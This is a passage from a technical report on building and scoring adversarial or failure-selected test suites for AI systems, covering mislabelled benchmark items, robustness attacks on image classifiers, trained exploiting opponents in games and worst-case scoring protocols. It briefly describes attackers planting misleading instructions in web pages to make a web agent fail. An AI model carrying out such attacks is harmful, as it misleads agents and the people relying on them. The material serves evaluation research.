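The percentages depend on who checks the labels. The two projects agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images, and by the second project's labels the error rate among the survivors was 69%. The rate rose with stricter selection under both projects' labels. But Guo's curve doesn't transfer reliably to other collections. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong would have wrong labels, and the measured rate was 67%.

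### Why ImageNet-A falls below the curve

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a classifier called ResNet-50 got wrong. Guo applied its selection rule to 10,000 validation images from the same 200 classes, of which 6.5% had wrong labels. The rule kept an image only if the classifier got it wrong in ten different crops, with low confidence in the correct label each time, and only 2.3% of the images qualified. For a selection this strict, the curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels, but the measured rate was 24.1%.

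The reason is that ResNet-50 could choose only among those 200 classes instead of ImageNet's full 1,000. Suppose it would call a photograph of a wolf a husky. If "husky" is not permitted, it may answer "wolf" instead, and the photograph drops out of the selection. The same can happen to a photograph of a coyote wrongly labeled "wolf" if "coyote" is not permitted. This seems to happen about as often with correct labels as with wrong ones, so it reduces the number of photographs selected without much changing the proportion that are mislabeled.

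With all 1,000 answers allowed, 6.9% of the images survived, and 28% of these had wrong labels, within 4 percentage points of the prediction. Restricting the answers removed two-thirds of the survivors, and the share with wrong labels fell slightly. On the curve, fewer survivors correspond to a stricter test, so the predicted share nearly doubled.

Before ImageNet-A was released, people also picked out clear pictures of single objects. For Guo, an annotator who hadn't seen any model's answers checked 200 of the images, reached a decision on 140, and found wrong labels on 10%, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. Human checks may also explain why annotators disagreed about answers less often in AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled models, than in an ordinary question set (10.5% of questions compared with 19.2%). AdVQA's builders had removed questions that people judged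 invalid.

### Audits of benchmarks for language models

Audits report very different rates of faulty items, partly because auditors select items for inspection differently. A rate measured on items that models often fail can't be applied to the whole benchmark, and a rate for the whole benchmark understates the share of faulty items in a suite made up of model failures.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined subsets of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to another. One faulty question described ten cattle stalls and then asked about "each of the twenty stalls". They removed 352 of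 600 questions about photographs, but two of the three sets of logic puzzles needed no changes.

These counts are out of all the questions in each subset, not just the failures. They are lower limits because the researchers didn't inspect questions where every model agreed with the answer key. The 27 faulty GSM8K questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the rate as 5%. For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures.

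OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model receives the report and the code, and hidden tests check its repair. Three engineers had reviewed each task before release. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each of them.

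They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). If none of the other 362 is faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4%. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so correct repairs without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

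Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Like a hinted agent's success, this doesn't show that the task is solvable without the extra information. An evaluator who counts it would assign regret to an honest agent for failing to guess the parameter's name.

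OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). A parallel review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would miss any broken task that the filter did not flag.

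The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. A model with that score failed 19.7% of them, so if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. One reason is that some tests are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete repairs pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Looking only at failures tends to miss this fault, because lenient tests turn wrong answers into passes.

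FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows that the method of checking can matter as much as the choice of items. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample, arranged by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that, after human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

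Because Epoch reviewed the benchmark rather than a set of often-failed problems, the 42% applies to the whole collection. The earlier estimate also came from a fair sample, but it could include only the errors that the second reviewers noticed, and it is difficult to check a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The two reviews may also have counted different things as errors, so the errors the mathematicians missed may not explain the whole gap.

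### Finding suspects from models' answers

Reviewers can't inspect every item in a large collection, but they can use disagreement among models to decide which to check first. If the strongest models' answers differ from an item's answer key while weaker models sometimes match it, the key may be wrong. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a score by estimating each model's ability and each item's properties from the same table of right and wrong answers.

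Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe each item with four numbers. The *floor* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the *ceiling* is the chance that a very strong one does. The *difficulty* b is the ability at which the chance lies halfway between them, and the *steepness* a determines how quickly it changes with ability. For a model of ability θ:

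chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a sound item, the ceiling is close to 1. On an item with a wrong key, it may be close to 0, because stronger models find the right answer and lose the point. Here are the chances for a question with four options, a floor of 0.25, a steepness of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5:

| Model's ability | Ceiling of 1 (sound key) | Ceiling of 0 (wrong key) |
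|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second version fits the models' answers better. This separates a difficult question, which the strongest models are more likely to get right, from one where greater ability makes a "correct" answer less likely.

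The method was applied to 114 models and almost 21,000 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong answer keys. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, while counting disagreement among all the models reached 73.5%. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the strong models, and an evaluator can get much of the benefit without fitting a statistical model. With a panel of only seven models, simple counting did slightly better than the statistical method.

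A weakness of these precision figures is that people didn't check all the answer keys. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but a mistake shared by all strong models could affect both the method and the check.

The method also can't identify faulty items when every model fails, because the results then show no relation between ability and success. Land and Bikel left out 27 items on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the key, and inspected them by hand. An adversarial suite may consist largely of such items.

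Unusually high agreement with wrong keys can also be a sign that a model saw the benchmark data in training. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate other models' responses, matched 78% of the keys that the method flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers haven't released the data needed to check whether this happened.

### What removing suspects can cost

Strong models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. Land and Bikel analysed 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, and flagged six as suspect. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible alternative to the keyed answer. Two experts had independently answered each question correctly before it entered the benchmark, so Land and Bikel treat the keys as right, though they didn't recheck them. If the keys are right, deleting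 the questions would hide mistakes that the best models share, which an adversarial suite is meant to find.

The method flagged 874 items, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of them as wrong or lacking a single best answer. By that classification, deleting every flagged item would discard about 166 sound ones. Land and Bikel recommend reviewing the flagged items rather than treating them as a list of corrections.

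Requiring a reference agent to pass each item has a similar drawback. In the example with 1,000 questions, the better model failed 50 faulty questions and 48 sound ones. Suppose a reference agent answers half of those 48 correctly and happens to match 5 of the 50 wrong answer keys. Keeping only the questions it passes lowers the faulty share from 51% to 17% (5 out of 29), but it also discards 24 sound questions that expose real weaknesses.

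Reviewing all 98 failures by hand would keep them, and is practical for a suite of this size. Reviewers should work out their own answers first, as the engineers in the SWE-bench Pro audit did before seeing the automated analysis, because otherwise they may adopt the models' shared view. They can correct a wrong answer key and keep the question, as Vendrow and colleagues did, and put undecided cases on a separate list.

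Careful checking doesn't necessarily make a suite easy. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that both relabelling projects confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Another 36 classifiers, not used in the selection, averaged 22% on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444 and 79% on the full validation set. Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures after cleaning. Given a sentence about stirring coffee with a pen, in which "it got full of ink", most of the models they tested in early 2025 wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

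Reviewing only the failures biases scores upwards, because a model may also have passed items it should have failed. Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, another collection of images selected by model failure, in two ways. Accepting either the original or the corrected label raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images with a corrected label, accepting only that label raised it from 64.3% to just 65.3%, because the classifier lost credit for naming objects that weren't in the picture. An evaluator who corrects an item should rescore every agent on it, recalculate the regret, and check a random sample of the items that agents passed.

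Repairs to a benchmark need checking too. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine twelve multiple-choice benchmarks for faults such as unclear wording and more than one correct option. It also examined earlier attempts to improve benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which had made an existing benchmark harder by adding options written by a language model and meant to be wrong. Accuracy fell as intended, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct. *BenchMarker*'s automatic judge isn't reliable enough to settle such cases alone, since GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 81% of judgements about writing faults, when always answering "no fault" would have agreed on 74%.

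## Attack suites when the strongest attack is also unknown

Some evaluators let an attacker alter each test to make the agent fail, for example by changing an image's pixels or planting misleading instructions in a web page. The agent's *worst-case score* is the lowest expected score that any permitted attack could cause. Evaluators can try only some of these attacks, and an untried one might lower the score further, so the measured score is an upper bound on the worst-case score.

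In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), an agent working on a simulated web completed 74.89% of its tasks when nobody interfered and 48.07% against attackers that the researchers had trained. When a stronger model, Kimi-K3, was the attacker under the same limits, the agent completed 23.00%. An evaluator who had tried only the trained attackers would have overstated the agent's worst-case score by at least 25 points.

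Regret under attack therefore contains two unknowns:

regret under attack = best achievable worst-case score − agent's worst-case score

Reference agents are less useful when the strongest attack is unknown, because a stronger attack might lower their scores too. A reference agent's measured score therefore no longer proves that the same score is achievable.

Suppose an image classifier has a measured *robust accuracy* of 70%, meaning that it labelled 70% of the images correctly whatever the attacks did to them. The table shows what follows from this figure alone, and then what each further piece of information adds to the row above:

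| What the evaluator knows | True robust accuracy | Best achievable robust accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier withstood the attacks on 70% of images | 0–70% | 0–100% | 0–100 points |
| A proof covers 60% of the images against every permitted attack | 60–70% | 60–100% | 0–40 points |
| No classifier can exceed 90% | 60–70% | 60–90% | 0–30 points |
| Another classifier has a proof for 75% of the images | 60–70% | 75–90% | 5–30 points |

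Only the last row proves that the classifier could have done better. If the other classifier's 75% were measured instead of proven, the regret could still be 0.

### Fixed attack ensembles

Attacks on image classifiers can make only small changes to the image. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Most attacks follow the *gradient*, which shows how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each value.

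An attack can fail even when a damaging change to the input exists. If a classifier is extremely confident, the computer may round the gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to search in. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this by dividing one classifier's outputs by a constant. This changed none of the classifier's decisions, but the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

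Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all four. Three of the attacks use the classifier's gradients. The fourth uses only its outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of them, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

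Rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, can change when a classifier is tested with an attack better suited to it. One classifier scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, ahead of another at 73.71%, but a better-suited attack lowers the first classifier's score to 73.10%, which reverses their order. In another of RobustBench's lists, a better-suited attack cut a classifier's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, which put it behind one with 42.66%.

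A measured score is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every attack stays within the limit on changes to the input. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified implementations among the reasons why robustness tests are unreliable. An implementation error can make a classifier look weaker than it is. In one disputed result, researchers reported cutting a defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the researchers' program measured each round of changes from the already altered image instead of the original, so over 20 rounds the changes could reach 160 instead of the permitted 8. The researchers acknowledged the mistake.

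With the limit enforced, Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20%. But Fort co-invented the defence and tested a stronger version than the other researchers had attacked, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the difference came from the error. The 20% figure is also preliminary, and a better attack might lower it.

### Measuring how close an attack comes

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to three features of evaluations based on AutoAttack:

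- **They usually report one size of change.** A classifier that is ahead when attacks may make small changes can fall behind when they may make larger ones.
- **They give no evidence of how close the attack came to the worst case.** A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack.
- **They use a fixed set of attacks.** An evaluator can't choose a cheaper approximation or pay for a stronger test.

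The objection about size is well supported. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size of the permitted change, measured by straight-line (ℓ2) distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. But they got these rankings by running AutoAttack at many sizes, so the problem is reporting only one size, not the attacks themselves. An evaluator who knows which size matters in practice can still use the ranking at that size.

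Their alternative runs a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail, and keeps the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. Robust accuracy at a given limit on the size of the change is then the share of images whose smallest known damaging change exceeds that limit. They call the curve of robust accuracy against the limit the *attack frontier*.

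Suppose one attack needs changes of size 5 and 9 to make a classifier fail on two images, and another needs 7 and 4. With a limit of 6, each attack succeeds on a different image, so robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone and 0% under both together.

To measure how close a smaller ensemble comes to the frontier, Scionis and colleagues calculate:

attack optimality = accuracy the ensemble removes, added up over all sizes ÷ accuracy the full pool removes, added up the same way

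An ensemble that matches the whole pool scores 1. The ensembles are built by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, raises this score most per extra query (one forward or backward pass through the classifier). This produces three ensembles, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before.

The ensembles were chosen using 17 classifiers and tested on 13 others. The results below compare the largest ensemble with AutoAttack. The ℓ1 norm measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to all the values, and the ℓ∞ norm measures it by the largest change to any one value.

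| Norm | Ensemble at least as close to the frontier | Ensemble at least as strong at the standard size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the standard ℓ∞ perturbation size, AutoAttack's estimates were lower, and therefore better, by 0.2 points on average. It also needed at most 6,691 queries on any of these classifiers. So there is little reason to replace AutoAttack in the most common kind of test, but the new ensembles are worth adding when the perturbation size or norm differs.

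The frontier includes only what the attacks in the pool found, so it isn't the true worst case. All of those attacks rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. AutoAttack offers some protection against this problem because it includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs. An ensemble can also have high optimality overall but miss failures at a particular perturbation size. On one ImageNet classifier, the largest ensemble scored 99.4% for ℓ∞ attacks, but at the standard size it lowered robust accuracy only to 33.1%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 32.2%.

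Their stand-in for the other unknown, the best defence, is a *defence frontier*, which combines the results of whichever classifier withstands the largest change on each image. Each classifier's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. The best CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87.7% for ℓ∞ attacks. The missing 12.3% isn't proven regret, because the frontier combines classifiers that do best on different images, and a stronger attack might lower the frontier.

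### Proven bounds

*Certification* bounds worst-case accuracy from below by proving that no permitted change to an input can alter the classifier's answer. Suppose a simple classifier answers "cat" whenever 3x − 2y is above 0, where x and y are two pixel values. For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, 3x − 2y is 1.0. If each value may change by at most 0.1, the lowest possible result is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is still above 0, so every attack within the limit fails.

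For a large neural network, an exact calculation usually takes too long. A certifier can instead calculate a range that contains every possible output, but the range may also include outputs that no permitted image produces. It may therefore fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. This gives:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

All three figures must refer to the same classifier, images and permitted change. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They calculate a ceiling of 67.49% from how much the classes overlap once attackers can alter the images. If that ceiling is right, at most 4.65 points of improvement remain, but the ceiling depends on an estimate of how the images in each class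 are distributed.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) calculate a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier on a given set of images. Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same third picture. A classifier has to give that picture one label, so it fails on at least one of the two. If 10 of 100 images form five separate pairs of this kind, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95%. Dai and colleagues extend the idea to conflicts among more than two classes. The full calculation takes too much computation to be practical, so they also use less demanding versions that give a range for the optimum.

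### Attacks that change what an image shows

A permitted change can turn a picture of a horse into something that people no longer recognise as a horse. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this limits robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, attacking the images during training, and fitted a formula to the results. For training images of perfect quality, it is:

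loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which corresponds to an accuracy plateau near 90%. Their best classifier reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, the top result on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

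Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that this classifier got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier, so a reasonable answer counted as a failure, as it would with a mislabelled photograph.

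Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but neither figure proves what the highest achievable accuracy is. The formula extrapolates from one family of networks and one approach to training. The human figure comes from images altered to fool one classifier, and attacks aimed at people might fool them more often. A classifier might also detect traces of the original object that people can't see. The team members also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before they were altered, so the attacks didn't cause all the human errors.

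If 90% is the true ceiling and AutoAttack found every damaging change, the classifier's regret is about 16 points. If AutoAttack missed any, the classifier's true robust accuracy is lower and its regret is larger.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49%. That may be too high, because the researchers checked only the images the classifier got wrong, and some of the images it got right may be invalid too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) had already described this kind of error, in which a change alters what the image shows but the classifier keeps its old answer. A robustness test that always expects the original label counts that error as a correct answer.

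Later work gives mixed evidence on how often attacks fool both people and classifiers. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, seeing a road in the altered picture of a house and a mountain in the altered picture of the sea. Two pictures are too few to estimate how often people and classifiers make the same mistakes.

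*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) compared 17 robust classifiers with people on images designed to make other classifiers disagree. The classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People found some of these images ambiguous, but the 14-point difference suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain all the classifiers' unusual answers. Evaluators should therefore have people check the altered images instead of assuming that a robust classifier fails only where people would.

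### Opponents trained to win

MADRID searched for starting positions that exposed TiZero's weaknesses. In a two-player game, an evaluator can also treat the opponent's policy as the attack and search for the opponent that does best against the agent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent's *exploitability* is how far it falls short of a perfect player when each faces its own strongest opponent, averaged over the two sides of the game.

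An agent's exploitability, its average shortfall from perfect play when moving first and second, can be calculated without knowing the best achievable score. Suppose a perfect player can guarantee v when moving first and −v when moving second, where v is unknown. Against its strongest opponent, our agent gets 0.1 when moving first and −0.5 when moving second. It falls short by v − 0.1 and −v + 0.5, which add up to 0.4 whatever v is, so its exploitability is half of that, 0.2. The evaluator needs to find the agent's strongest opponent but doesn't need to find a perfect player.

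Computing the strongest opponent exactly is still too hard in large games. One form of two-player poker, for example, has about 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore hold the agent's policy fixed and train an opponent to beat it, using reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves. The trained opponent may not be the strongest, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

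They checked the method on policies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. In a simplified poker game, the trained opponent won 86% of the possible amount from a player that acted at random. In a larger poker game, they compared it with *local best response*, an existing method that relies on a hand-written rule for poker:

| Policy under attack | Share of possible winnings, trained opponent | Share of possible winnings, local best response |
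|---|---|---|
| Always calls (matches the bet) | 69% | 99% |
| Acts at random | 99% | 65% |

Each method missed about a third of the possible winnings against one of these very weak policies. Running both and keeping the better result would have avoided these errors, for the same reason that ensembles help with images.

A nearly perfect player isn't necessarily a strong attacker either. In the simplified poker game, a program very close to perfect play won only about 30% of what it could have won from a weak agent. Perfect play protects a player against every opponent but doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random is perfect play but only breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock.

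Timbers and colleagues also trained and attacked their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In chess, the trained opponent learned to beat an early version but not later ones. They suggest that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. Even with search, their AlphaZero chess program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, another chess program, so the trained opponent's failure was no evidence that AlphaZero was hard to beat.

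In Go, the trained opponent learned to beat the study's AlphaZero agent reliably, but the wins depended on how the software scored the final position. Human players would have removed stones that were certain to be captured and given AlphaZero the win. Whether this counts as a weakness depends on which scoring rules the evaluator cares about.

Specially trained opponents beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, so its worst-case win rate is below 3%. A perfect player would win at least half its games on average if it played each colour equally often. If the 97% figure also comes from an equal split of colours, KataGo falls at least 47 percentage points short of perfect play. This bound holds even though nobody knows how to play Go perfectly.

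Later work also uses trained opponents to improve players. *ApproxED* (2023) estimates exploitability in games with continuous choices, such as how much to bid, and adjusts the players' strategies to reduce it. The resulting strategies still need testing against new opponents, because the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the trained opponents exploit the players.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one losing line can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it wins. In their Go experiments, giving AlphaZero more time to search didn't stop the attack, but the opponent took significantly longer to learn it.

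## Assembling the suite and measuring on it

Choosing the 100 candidate tests on which the agent does worst usually makes a poor suite, whether "worst" means the lowest score or the highest estimated regret.

### Why the worst tests make a poor suite

The tests at the top of the ranking often expose the same weakness. If our agent can't open locked doors, its 100 worst mazes may all contain one. Once the developers fix that fault, the agent's score rises on all 100 mazes and the suite exposes few other weaknesses. MADRID's archive avoids this by keeping separate levels for each part of the football pitch. An evaluator could similarly limit how many mazes share any one feature, such as locked doors or long corridors.

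The suite is also fitted to the agent whose failures went into it. Suppose two agents each pass 800 of 1,000 tests, and their failures are unrelated. On the 200 tests that the first agent fails, it scores 0 and the second scores about 80%, although they are equally good overall. A new version of the first agent that fails just as many tests, but different ones, will also score above 0.

Finally, some tests reach the top of the ranking by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every one of 10,000 tests, and the evaluator runs each test ten times. The agent will fail all ten runs on about 10 tests and succeed only once on about 98 others. The worst 1% therefore consists of about 10 tests with no successes and 90 with one, an average success rate of 9%. If the evaluator runs the same 100 tests again, the agent will succeed about 50% of the time.

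More runs help only slowly. With 100 runs per test, the worst 1% would still average about 37%. But selection works well when the tests truly differ in difficulty. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on 9,900 tests and 10% of the time on the other 100, ten runs each are enough to find nearly all the hard ones, and fresh runs on the selected tests again average about 10%. The gap between the selected tests' averages on the original and fresh runs therefore shows how much of the selection was luck.

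Selecting tests by regret has the same problem with both agents' scores, because it favours tests on which the agent was unlucky and the reference agent was lucky. The evaluator therefore has to rerun both agents.

### The CVaR protocol

*No Regrets* includes a protocol for comparing trained agents that uses fresh runs. Its measure is close to *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which here means the average success rate on the worst given percentage of levels:

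1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the agent for ten attempts on each level.
3. Select the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%, which is 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and report its average success rate in the new runs only.

The researchers repeated this for several percentages and for five or ten separately trained copies of each agent. They tested each agent on its own worst levels, so no agent was put at a disadvantage by levels chosen from another agent's failures.

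Training methods that scored about the same on average or on standard tests differed on the worst levels. On the wheeled-robot task, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole set of levels, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability, the paper's own method, did better on the worst levels, across a wide range of percentages used to define the worst. In simple mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels from earlier studies, but the paper's method was significantly ahead on the worst random ones.

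The result also depends on the pool. When the researchers halved the maximum number of obstacles, their method kept its lead with the robot, but all the methods performed about equally well in the mazes. A CVaR figure therefore means little without a description of how the evaluator generated the levels.

Fresh runs give an unbiased score for the selected levels, but those may not be the agent's true worst levels. The true worst 100 have the lowest true average of any 100 levels, so the fresh-run score tends to overstate the true CVaR. The score from the selection runs tends to understate it. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true figure, which is 9% to 50% in the example with 10,000 equal tests.

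Finding the single worst test is much harder. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that if results on one test tell us nothing about the others, estimating the worst expected result to within ε can take a number of runs proportional to the number of tests divided by ε². For 10,000 tests and an ε of 0.05, that is on the order of 4 million runs, compared with 100,000 in the protocol's first pass. They also prove limits on certifying claims such as "this model always adds correctly", because a model can make all its errors on cases that nobody has tested. Passing a suite therefore doesn't generally prove that a model has no failures, though a suite can prove that failures exist.

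### Solvable levels with different maximums

The protocol leaves out impossible levels and assumes an agent could always succeed on the rest. If that is true, the levels with the lowest scores also have the highest regret. But *No Regrets* counts a level as solvable if the goal can be reached, which doesn't show how well an agent with the robot's limited view could do.

The robot's sensors reach 6 metres in a space 11 metres across, so it may have to choose between two routes without seeing which is a dead end. In that case, as with the T-shaped mazes, no single policy can solve every level, so the worst 1% may include levels on which the agent could only guess. The protocol would also pick maze B before maze C, even though our agent could improve more in C.

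The check is even weaker with several robots. For a set of random four-robot levels, the researchers checked each robot's path separately. Two robots that have to pass each other in a narrow corridor may each have a path to their goal even though they can't both get through.

A second comparison in the paper comes closer to measuring regret. For each pair of training methods, the researchers count how many levels fall at each combination of the two methods' solve rates. If one method nearly always solves a level and the other nearly always fails, the failing method has scored below what is achievable, provided the result holds up in fresh runs.

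### Reproducing a large pool with a few tests

Running each agent 100,000 times is practical in a fast simulator, but not if each test takes an hour or needs a human opponent. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called RPOSST that replaces a large pool of tests with a few weighted ones. An agent's score on these few tests should be close to its score on the whole pool. The method doesn't need the best achievable score, because it compares two scores of the same agent.

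The evaluator first runs some existing agents, the *tuning agents*, on every test in the pool. The results form a matrix with a row for each test and a column for each agent. Here is a small example:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Test 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Test 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Average of all four** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
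| **Tests 1 and 4, equal weights** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Tests 1 and 4, weights 0.3 and 0.7** | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With equal weights, the estimate of agent X's score from tests 1 and 4 is off by 0.10. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the largest error is 0.02.

But the evaluator may later decide that some tests matter more than others. If test 3 counts twice as much as each of the others, the pool scores become 0.52, 0.62 and 0.58. The short test then overstates X's score by 0.10 and puts X first, although X is now last. RPOSST therefore takes a range of possible *target weightings* and looks for a short test that works for all of them:

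error = the size of the difference between the agent's score on the short test and its score on the pool under the target weighting

The method treats the choice as a game between a designer, who wants small errors, and an adversary, who wants large ones. Each round of this *k-of-N game* works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a few tests and their weights.
2. The program draws N random combinations of a tuning agent and a target weighting.
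3. The adversary keeps the k combinations with the largest errors.
4. The designer's loss is the average of those k errors, and the designer adjusts the weights to reduce it.

If k equals N, the designer minimises the average error. With k = 1 and N = 100, the designer concentrates on roughly the worst 1% of combinations. If there are finitely many combinations, the program can skip the random draws and calculate the average over the worst 1% exactly. This average is also a CVaR, but of errors in the short test instead of scores on the worst levels.

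Morrill and colleagues recommend the version in which the adversary sees which tests the designer has chosen. This version produces one fixed short test, so the results for different agents are comparable. Another version draws a new set of tests for each agent, which makes comparison harder.

The program has to consider every possible set of tests. There are 1,035 ways to choose 2 tests from 46, but about 170 billion ways to choose 3 from 10,000. For large pools, the evaluator can instead add tests one or a few at a time, though this may make the short test less accurate.

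### What the guarantee covers

Morrill and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method comes close to the best short test of the chosen size. After T rounds with m tests, the excess error is at most a constant times √(m/T), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. When the program has to draw combinations at random, a similar guarantee holds with a certain probability.

The guarantee limits how much worse the chosen test can be than the best short test, but not how large its error can be. If no two tests can represent the pool well, RPOSST finds the best pair available, which still represents the pool poorly. It also takes the results matrix as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover sampling noise in the scores.

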